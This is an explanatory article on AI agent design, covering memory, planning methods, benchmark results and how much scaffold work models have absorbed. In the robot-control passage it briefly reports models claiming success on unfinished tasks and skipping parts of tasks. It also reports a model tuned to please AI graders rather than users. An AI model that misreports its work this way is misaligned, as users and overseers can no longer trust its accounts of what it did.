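The company should compare the results trip by trip. Say the agent gets 50 of 100 trips right without memory and 60 with it. If memory fixed 15 trips and spoiled 5, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If it fixed 30 and spoiled 20, the total would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time.

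These percentages are valid only if the trips don't affect each other. With memory they can, because one wrong note about a hotel could spoil the next ten bookings. The company therefore needs to repeat the whole sequence several times, with the trips in a different order each time. Asawa and colleagues ran each of their tasks five times for this reason.

The cost of an attempt has to include writing notes, searching them, reading them and cleaning them up between sessions. If an attempt costs $1.00 without memory and succeeds half the time, each success costs $2.00. If memory raises the success rate to 60% but the cost of an attempt to $1.30, each success costs about $2.17. Memory could still be worth paying for if a failed booking costs the company more than the tokens do.

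## How is planning added to an agent, and can the models plan?

Developers add planning to an agent by having the model reason before each action, write a plan before it starts, compare several plans, or save lessons and skills from earlier attempts. Researchers disagreed for years about whether language models could plan at all. On puzzles with exact rules, the best models now do about as well as specialised planning software. There is much less evidence about open-ended work, where the goal is vague and the plan has to change along the way.

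### Reasoning between actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, adds written thoughts to the usual agent loop, so the model alternates between thoughts and actions. It appeared five months before AutoGPT and became a standard design for agents. Before the agent planning the Lisbon trip searches for flights, the model might write that the traveller won't fly before nine, so the departure times matter. When the results arrive, it might write that the cheapest flight leaves at 8:40, so it should look at the next cheapest. Like the plan in AutoGPT's replies, a thought has no direct effect, but it can influence the actions that follow.

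Yao and colleagues tested this with PaLM, a Google language model, on the household chores of ALFWorld and the shopping site WebShop. Each ALFWorld prompt included two example games with thoughts written by a person. PaLM won 71% of 134 games with the best of six such prompts, and 45% with the best prompt that left out the thoughts. In WebShop, thoughts raised the share of correct purchases from 30% to 40%. Without thoughts, the model tended to lose track of what had happened. In one ALFWorld game, it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

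On questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, PaLM got 27.4% right with ReAct, slightly less than the 29.4% it got by reasoning from memory without searching. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method and found that invented facts caused 56% of the failures without searches and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. They suspected that always picking the most probable token caused the loops, and METR's researchers suspected the same cause a year later.

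The reason for ReAct's success is also in doubt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and traced the gains mainly to example games that closely resembled the one the model had to play. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. If the paper is right, the 26-point difference in ALFWorld is weak evidence of how well the model would plan a task without a similar example to follow.

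### Writing the plan first

An agent can also write a whole plan before it acts. For the Lisbon trip, it might plan to choose the flights, book a hotel for those nights, and spend what remains of the €1,500 on day trips. The scaffold then has the model carry out one step at a time. The traveller can correct the plan before the agent spends any money. But if the chosen flight sells out, the later steps have the wrong dates unless the scaffold has the model plan again.

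*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured the benefit of planning in a writing task. GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending with a sentence picked at random. Its passages averaged 6.19 out of 10 for coherence when it wrote them straight away and 6.93 when it planned them first. GPT-4 also scored the passages, so the difference isn't very convincing. The test also favours plans that never change, because nothing unexpected can happen halfway through writing a passage.

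When GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted for the best, then did the same with five passages, the average rose to 7.56. Some of the researchers also compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the passage chosen by voting in 41 pairs and the single-plan passage in 21.

### Searching a tree of possible plans

Voting on complete plans is a simple case of the method that gives *Tree of Thoughts* its name. The full method compares partial solutions and drops the bad ones early. Yao and colleagues' main test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The tree below shows some of the possible steps for 4, 9, 10 and 13:

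```
4, 9, 10, 13
├── 13 − 9 = 4      leaves 4, 4, 10
│   ├── 10 − 4 = 6  leaves 4, 6      → 4 × 6 = 24, solved
│   └── 4 + 4 = 8   leaves 8, 10     → impossible
├── 10 − 4 = 6      leaves 6, 9, 13
│   └── 13 − 9 = 4  leaves 4, 6      → 4 × 6 = 24, solved
└── 4 + 9 = 13      leaves 10, 13, 13 → impossible
```

The scaffold builds the tree level by level:

1. It asks the model to propose several next steps from the numbers that remain.
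2. It asks the model three times whether each result can still reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. It keeps the five most promising results and repeats the process from each of them.
4. After three levels only one number remains, and the scaffold returns the best solution.

A model that writes a single solution from left to right can't recover if it starts with 4 + 9, because the numbers it has left, 10, 13 and 13, can't make 24. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps this way, known as chain of thought, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step.

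On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain of thought and 74% with the tree. With the tree keeping only one result per level instead of five, it solved 45%. Some of the gain came from making more attempts, since when GPT-4 wrote 100 chains of thought for each game, at least one was correct in 49% of games. The tree still solved more games, and it didn't need anyone to pick out the correct attempt.

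However, the method takes a lot of computation. If the model proposes eight steps from each result, one game takes 11 replies to propose steps and 264 to judge them. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of steps almost instantly. The four starting numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined in up to six ways. The second step has three pairs and the last has one, so there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences.

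The search also depends on the model's judgement. In a test with small crosswords, GPT-4 solved 4 of 20 puzzles with the tree, but it sometimes abandoned a correct solution because it mistook a rare word, such as "agend" (an obsolete form of "agendum"), for an error. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%.

### Learning from failed attempts

Reflexion, from 2023, has the model write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and puts that lesson in the prompt for the next one. If a hotel's website rejects the traveller's card, the lesson might be to try her other card first. In the original experiments, GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

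This method suits programming because a test can show immediately that an attempt has failed, whereas a traveller may not discover that a hotel is bad until she arrives. According to *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025), the lessons tend to help with further attempts at the same task but carry over little, if at all, to other tasks.

Voyager, also from 2023, saves skills instead of lessons. It plays Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials and build things from them. The model writes each skill as a short program, such as one that makes a pickaxe, and the scaffold runs it in the game. If the program fails, the model gets the error and revises the program. If it works, the scaffold stores it with a plain-English description so the agent can find it later and use it within more complicated programs. Voyager found 3.3 times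 as many different items as the agents its developers compared it with, including AutoGPT.

A tested program is more reliable than a written lesson because the agent can run it without working out the steps again. This is especially useful in Minecraft, where a recipe that works once keeps working. But a program for booking a hotel could stop working when the website changes.

### The case that models can't plan

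Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues argued that none of this amounted to planning. Their main evidence came from PlanBench, a set of problems from research on automated planning. The best-known ones involve stacking coloured blocks. The prompt, which *ARBOR* (2026) reprints, describes four actions: pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

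Suppose a red block is on a blue one, an orange block is on the table, and the goal is to have the blue block on the orange one. The shortest plan has four steps:

1. Unstack the red block from the blue one.
2. Put the red block down.
3. Pick up the blue block.
4. Stack the blue block on the orange one.

Skipping the second step makes the plan invalid, because the hand is still holding the red block. A program can therefore check any plan exactly by following it one action at a time.

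In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 such problems (35%), each with only three to five blocks. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 succeeded (78%). The researchers then disguised the words without changing the rules, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". GPT-4 solved only one of the 600 disguised problems, which a conventional planning program would solve as easily as the originals.

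This drop is good evidence that GPT-4 was relying on what it had read about blocks. The disguise may also have made the problems harder to read, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4 still solved only 10% in a later test where the prompt explained what each disguised word meant.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, distinguished knowing what usually goes into a plan from making the steps work together. A model can write a good-looking wedding plan because it has read many, and nobody checks whether every step is possible. For a trip to Lisbon, it might suggest a museum, a day trip and a restaurant that are all good choices but can't fit into the same day. Kambhampati and colleagues thought the tests of ReAct and Reflexion had largely avoided this problem by using tasks whose parts rarely interfered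 with each other.

They also argued that a model couldn't fix its plans by checking them, because it was no better at checking than at planning. In an experiment on colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers. It sometimes rejected a correct colouring and then settled on a wrong one. They raised a similar objection to *Tree of Thoughts*, saying that GPT-4's judgements in the Game of 24 were often wrong.

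Their more theoretical argument was that a model can't be reasoning properly, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. This argument seems weaker to me than the experiments, since a model can spend more time on a hard question by writing more tokens before it answers.

 In 2024 they dismissed this possibility as merely changing the prompt, but it became the basis of the models that overturned their results.

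### Letting the model propose and a program check

Kambhampati and colleagues didn't conclude that language models were useless for planning. They proposed LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests plans and separate programs check them:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. Each checker tests one requirement, such as the budget or the order of the steps.
3. If any essential check fails, the scaffold sends the errors to the model, which writes a new plan.
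4. The loop ends when a plan passes every essential check or the scaffold reaches its limit on attempts.

Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried this on 50 block-stacking problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of them. If those 50 were typical of its failures, feedback would have raised its overall score from about 34% to 88%. On disguised problems it fixed only 5 of 50, because a checker can't help much if the model never suggests a good plan.

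Kambhampati and colleagues also tested the approach on a set of travel-planning problems, where the best existing methods solved only 0.7% with GPT-3.5. Adding automatic checks raised the success rate about sixfold, to roughly 4%. The checks covered firm limits, such as the budget, and common-sense requirements, such as a variety of attractions.

A plan that passes is only as reliable as the checkers and their data. A program can confirm that the Lisbon flights leave after nine and that the whole trip costs less than €1,500, but not that the traveller will enjoy Sintra. It will also approve a visit to a closed museum if the opening hours it uses are out of date.

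### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Kambhampati and two colleagues tested it within a week, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024):

| Model | Block problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
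|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

When the researchers replaced the disguised words with random strings, o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also solved 94% of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, and 52% when the words were disguised. GPT-4 had solved at most 14% of the undisguised delivery problems.

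On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%. The model must have made more mistakes per step as the number of blocks grew, because compounding errors alone can't explain the drop. Even if every original problem had taken only two steps and every longer one 40, a constant error rate per step would have given $0.978^{20} \approx 64\%$. The model also seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning it could write, which may have lowered its score.

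o1-preview was also bad at recognising impossible goals. Of 100 problems with no solution, it identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote full but invalid plans for 54. For the rest, it returned an empty plan without explanation. An agent with this weakness might keep trying to arrange a trip that can't meet all the traveller's conditions instead of asking which one she would give up.

Since then, reasoning models have improved enough to compete with conventional planners, which are programs built to search for valid sequences of actions. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. Their results, which now include a model from 2026, were as follows:

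| System | Problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 |

The models could have recognised familiar puzzles under the disguise. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds and never the others. But its score fell by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the rest. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain its success.

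Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure. It solved all 45 problems about using spanners but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, where one of the planners solved 34. Using the best of the three planners for each kind of problem would have solved 253 in total, eight more than Gemini.

The newest results on PlanBench vary widely by model and method. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of disguised block problems by itself, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when it translated each problem into a formal language and a conventional planner found the solution.

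The 33% may understate GPT-5.4's ability, because the settings may have allowed it little reasoning. It averaged about 28% across four kinds of PlanBench problem, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Another model graded the answers, and regrading the same answers sometimes changed a score by several percentage points. Corrêa and colleagues' results are more reliable because a program checked the plans.

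An outside planner doesn't always help, either. On hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini 3 Flash solved 76% alone and 68% with the planner. The planner solves exactly the problem it receives, so a mistake in the translation can cause failure on a puzzle that the model could have solved directly.

Language models can now plan by themselves on puzzles of this kind, contrary to the claim that they can't. The argument for an outside checker has held up better, because even the best models' plans aren't guaranteed to be valid. Checking a plan usually takes little compute, and Valmeekam and colleagues found that it improved o1's results too.

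Cost is still a strong reason to use a conventional planner where one is available. In 2024, o1-preview cost $42 per 100 block problems and took about 40 seconds for each. A planner solved all of them on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. Prices have changed since, but Corrêa and colleagues still found that models used far more computing power and energy than planners. Planners are also still clearly better when the task is to find the shortest plan rather than any valid one.

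### Planning when the goal is vague

A block puzzle comes with a starting position, a full list of permitted actions and an exact definition of success. Real tasks usually lack some of this information. A traveller might ask for "a relaxing trip", and the agent has to work out what she means, find out which flights exist, and change the plan when a hotel fills up.

Even a simple travel puzzle can be ambiguous. La Malfa and colleagues also tested models on planning trips with a set number of days in each city. GPT-5.4 scored 5%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%. Looking into the low scores, the researchers found that the answer key counted a travel day as a day in both cities, while some OpenAI models counted it only in the city of departure. A person planning a real trip could settle this with one question, but the benchmark marked the models' interpretation as wrong.

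Tests with pictures lack some of the neat description that block puzzles provide. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench despite its name, has 699 questions about physical surroundings, including what steps to take and in what order. The best of 28 models got 75% right. Misleading evidence could lead the models to wrong answers, and a model with a high overall score wasn't necessarily good at every kind of question. Since the models only answered questions, the benchmark doesn't measure whether they could recover when a step failed.

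In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) tested recovery more directly. They had language models control a simulated robot that had to put a mug, a box and a cube in a cupboard, or swap two objects. The robot could look around, move, grab and place things, write plans on a scratchpad, and search its memories of earlier tasks. If an action failed, the model was told why, for example that the shelf was already occupied.

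The models sometimes changed their plans after such failures, although no code required it. They also reported success on unfinished tasks and sometimes skipped parts of a task. AutoGPT had the same problem judging its own work in 2023. The example run that Shaji and colleagues describe used Claude Sonnet 4, which is much older than current models, so those may do better.

Changing a plan at the right time is a separate skill from writing one. An agent that never reconsiders will keep following an outdated plan, but reconsidering at every step may prevent it from ever finishing the task. Wray and colleagues note that many older AI systems had an explicit step for committing to a plan and another for deciding whether to drop it. ReAct has neither step, and they suggest testing whether adding a commitment step would improve it.

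It isn't clear how much an explicit written plan still helps current models. In *Plan-Bench*, models did better with extended reasoning, especially on multi-step questions, which suggests that working out the steps in advance is still useful. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) reports a benefit from means-ends analysis, an old planning method that chooses each step to reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal. Neither result shows that an agent needs a separate plan in a file. Shaji and colleagues' agent had a scratchpad, but their experiments focused on the choice of model and the memory of earlier tasks.

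A written plan can help an agent work out its steps before acting and keep a record of them for later. Reasoning models have probably made it unnecessary only for the first purpose. They can work out the steps without planning instructions from a scaffold, so prompting them for a plan may add little on a short task. But in a job that lasts for days, the model's reasoning is lost when the scaffold clears or compacts the context window, while a saved plan survives. To measure how much a saved plan helps, researchers would have to compare the same agent with and without one on long tasks whose goals change partway through.

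## How much of the scaffold's work has the model taken over?

Models now choose their next step, criticise their own work and call tools without the elaborate prompts that AutoGPT needed. Most of the progress since 2023 seems to have come from the models, because in coding tests the same model usually does about as well in a simple scaffold as in an elaborate one. But a scaffold that throws away what the model has worked out can still lower the model's score by about a third.

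### Two expectations

Herd expected in 2023 that memory, planning and self-checking would strengthen one another. If so, developers who kept adding and tuning parts should have kept getting better results from the same model.

The opposite view is that training makes hand-built structure unnecessary. In a talk that Sequoia Capital describes, Harrison Chase, the chief executive of LangChain, asked whether better models would take over the reasoning and planning that developers were building around them. This had already happened with chain of thought, which began as an instruction in the prompt and later became something models did by default. Chase expected the same to happen with general reasoning, but developers would still have to supply whatever was specific to a profession or a company, since a software engineer plans differently from a scientist.

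A useful comparison holds either the model or the scaffold fixed and changes the other. Both changed between 2023 and 2026, so comparing agents from those years can't show how much of the scaffold's work the model has taken over.

### The same model in different scaffolds

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether those two products get much more out of a model than the two general-purpose scaffolds METR normally uses. One is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, makes several model calls before every action. One call gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the top-rated action.

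Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions, which include keeping a to-do list on long tasks, and their makers tuned them for their own models. METR estimated the length of task that each combination of model and scaffold could complete half the time. It then recalculated the estimates on many resamples of its data to see how much the result depended on chance.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Resamples in which the company's scaffold won |
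|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The choice of scaffold made no detectable difference to Opus 4.5's performance. GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Codex, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. The same extra structure may therefore help one model and hinder another.

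The test may be a little unfair to the companies' scaffolds. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could have moderately improved their results. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. A token shortage doesn't seem to explain the result, since raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate.

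AutoGPT's plans had too little influence on what it did, but in one run of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, a written plan may have done harm by having too much. The model made a four-step plan, found only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted the solution anyway instead of going back.

Other coding tests have found that the choice of scaffold has little effect on success rates but a large effect on token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a given model's success rates in different scaffolds were within 8 percentage points of each other, and nearly all the differences could have been due to chance. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Each scaffold also tended to fail in the same ways with both models tested. OpenCode, for example, tended to idle in loops or run out of time.

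If Herd was right that parts strengthen one another, years of tuning should have improved results. *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) provides a small test of this over a shorter period. The researchers kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. That range is eight tasks, and some of it is probably luck. Developers also release new versions to make changes that this benchmark doesn't measure, such as adding features, so the result is only mild evidence against Herd.

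One exception is that Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, a scaffold researchers built for reproducing the results of scientific papers. This may be because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one, much as detailed memory instructions did in Anthropic's experiments.

### Different models in the same scaffold

Changing the model usually matters much more than changing the scaffold. This was already clear in 2023, when AutoGPT did far better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. A more recent series of results comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026. Its simple two-dimensional games have no instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

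ARC Prize tests models on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in a standard setup with no tools or special features. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

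ARC Prize also tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, where it scored 100%. This suggests that the scores above are weaker evidence than they seem for the view that training makes scaffolds unnecessary.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 has two scores for one model

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found two problems in the standard setup. The model reasons privately before each action, and the setup discarded that reasoning after the action. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

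OpenAI's own version kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The table gives the scores on ARC Prize's semi-private games and the cost of each run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, for four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

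| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapted setup than with maximum effort in the standard one. ("Harness" is another word for a scaffold.) Keeping track of earlier work helped more than thinking harder at each step. The adapted setup also used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved in both setups.

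In the standard column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning effort than with a little. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps.

The new model accounts for only part of the improvement in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column. The first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. Of the 92 points between them, about 55 came from changing the model and 37 from changing the setup. This split counts the model change first. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably also have gained a good deal from the adapted setup, so counting the setup change first would attribute less of the improvement to the new model.

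ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a way to compare every company's models under equal conditions, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also reports. It now publishes both scores because the adapted one measures something different, how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The adapted score is more useful for someone choosing an agent, since nobody would deliberately run an agent in a way that erases its reasoning.

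Other developers have got large gains from their own scaffolds. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents scaffold, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The size of the gain is uncertain because Strands Agents tested its own scaffold and may have used different games from those in the official test.

Weaker models can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game a few actions at a time, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that outlast the context window. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 5.81%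 in ARC Prize's own October test. The models and games differ, so the files can't explain the whole gap, and Frieder attributes the agent's result to many choices in design and training.

Scaffolds matter a lot in these games but little in METR's tests, probably because coding leaves a record outside the model. An agent that loses track of its earlier reasoning can reread the code and rerun its tests. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the agent knows the rules only from conclusions it has drawn from earlier moves, so it has to start over if the scaffold discards them. A simple scaffold is enough as long as it keeps the information the model needs.

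This only partly matches Herd's prediction. Memory does make planning far more effective, even in the strongest models. But the adapted setup has no separate planner or critic, only the model's own reasoning and a summary of it.

### What moved into the model and what stayed outside

AutoGPT had to instruct the model how to think, what to criticise and how to format a command. Models now learn much of this in training. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long.

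| Part of AutoGPT | Where the work happens in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | In the model |
| Criticising its own plan | Mostly in the model's private reasoning |
| Naming a command in the right format | In the model, though the scaffold still runs the command |
| Deciding what to remember | Shared: the model writes notes and summaries, and the scaffold stores them |
| Starting and coordinating helper agents | Shared: the model can ask for helpers, and the scaffold runs them |
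| Keeping files between sessions | In the scaffold |
| Permissions and approvals | In the scaffold, under rules the user sets |
| Scheduling | In the scaffold |

Some models now write part of the scaffold as well. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat, for predicting patrols, and for checking its predictions against its observations. In 2023 a developer would have had to write such a planner.

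Models are unlikely to take over the functions at the bottom of the table, however capable they become. A model does nothing between calls, so something else has to start it on Thursday morning to check the fares to Lisbon. Its weights don't change when the traveller books a hotel, so the scaffold has to record the booking in a file. A spending limit is most useful when the model is wrong, which is a good reason for ordinary code to enforce it.

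OpenAI's business products follow this division. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents that have their own files, tools and stored memory, and that teams can run on a schedule. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that users of ChatGPT Work, a related product, decide what the agent can access and when it needs approval.

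Moving a function from the scaffold into the model doesn't make it reliable. Mowshowitz considers GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent and good at producing work that an AI grader will like, but poor at working out what the user wants. If such a model checks its own plan for a trip, it could approve one the user didn't want.

It's also getting harder to tell the model's work from the scaffold's, because companies develop them together. OpenAI updated Codex's scaffold when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the two together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came from each.

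### What became of AutoGPT's design

The company behind AutoGPT raised $12 million in October 2023. It later turned the program into a platform where users build agents by connecting blocks, each of which performs one action. This let users decide much of the order of steps, which the original program had left to GPT-4.

Other developers moved in the same direction in 2024. Sequoia Capital places the agents of that period on a range from those in which the model only sorts requests among paths that a programmer has written to fully autonomous agents like AutoGPT. The successful products, mainly in customer support and coding, were in between. A travel-planning agent of this type might always handle flights, then hotels, then day trips, with the model making choices only within each stage. Such limits were worth the effort when the best agents solved 12 to 13% of SWE-bench tasks.

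Sequoia Capital noted that a fully autonomous agent needs very little code, at the extreme just a loop in which the model repeatedly picks an action. METR's ReAct scaffold is close to that, and by early 2026 Opus 4.5 did as well in it as in Claude Code. AutoGPT's failures were therefore probably due more to its model than to its basic loop.

Developers have since returned to general agents. OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger, became popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps and keeps its memory in text files. Unlike AutoGPT, it has a timer that prompts the model at intervals to check whether there is anything to do.

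OpenAI launched a commercial product of this kind, Dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that learn a user's preferences and take on continuing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments within a budget. They keep working after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). At first only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, could have one on a personal account. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, attributes this partly to the amount of computing Dots needed, and reports that greater efficiency allowed OpenAI to include them in the cheaper Plus plan from 2 December. Meta offers a competing agent called Muse.

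The traveller in the Lisbon example could ask a Dot to watch fares for weeks and tell her when a suitable flight gets cheaper. This is close to what AutoGPT's users hoped for in 2023. But she has to approve the purchase if the Dot buys the ticket through ChatGPT's payment feature.

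## Does an agent need to learn in its weights?

Notes are probably enough for the facts of a job, such as a traveller's allergy or the layout of a database. Skills are harder to store in notes. In one experiment from late 2026, a small model became much better at unfamiliar puzzles after researchers trained its weights, while notes did not measurably help. In another experiment, however, text in the context window produced most of the improvement, and weight training added little.

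### The argument that notes can't teach a skill

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, described in a 2025 essay for the podcast spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. Patel rated them five out of ten and complained mainly that they never got better. If Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraph, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended.

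Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play. No student would learn this way, however good the instructions became. Patel expected text summaries to fail similarly, especially outside programming. Even in programming, Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because its summary left out the reason for it.

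The analogy probably overstates the problem, because a beginner can't play at all, while a language model already has many of the skills a job requires. The model is more like a professional musician who joins a new band and reads notes about its songs. The notes would help, though they might not convey the band's taste.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that frozen weights explain many of the odd failures of otherwise capable models. Gwern reasons that all but the simplest tasks require some learning along the way, and that a released model can learn only through its context window, which is far too weak.

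Steve Newman's *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, objects to storing memory in a vector database outside the network, where training does not improve it. By contrast, a language model uses attention to select relevant text from its context window, and attention is part of the network, so it improves during training along with everything else.

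In Newman's example, a man arranging a cable box repair might remember that the last technician had trouble parking, and ask his wife to take the car to work. A search for similar text could just as easily return the technician's name instead. Long-term memory also has to pick a few facts from millions, while attention picks from thousands.

Some of Newman's objections no longer apply. Newman pointed out that a chatbot with an append-only history could never remove a finished item from a to-do list, but agents can now edit files. Newman also thought that training a model to manage a database would take a major advance, but Memory-R1 later trained a model to do a simple version of this with 152 questions. The parking example is still hard, because nothing in "fix the cable box" resembles the relevant memory.

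### The argument for a separate memory

When AutoGPT was new, Herd objected to a sceptic who seemed to dismiss such programs for lacking long-term memory. Herd argued that their stores of past events were a long-term memory, and that people also have a separate system for particular events, called episodic memory. Without one, a network has to change its weights a lot to learn an event from a single exposure, which overwrites what it already knows. Herd expected advanced agents to learn in their weights too, but didn't think this would replace episodic memory, and acknowledged that only experiments could settle the question. The sceptic answered that AutoGPT's memory still seemed more like searching old email.

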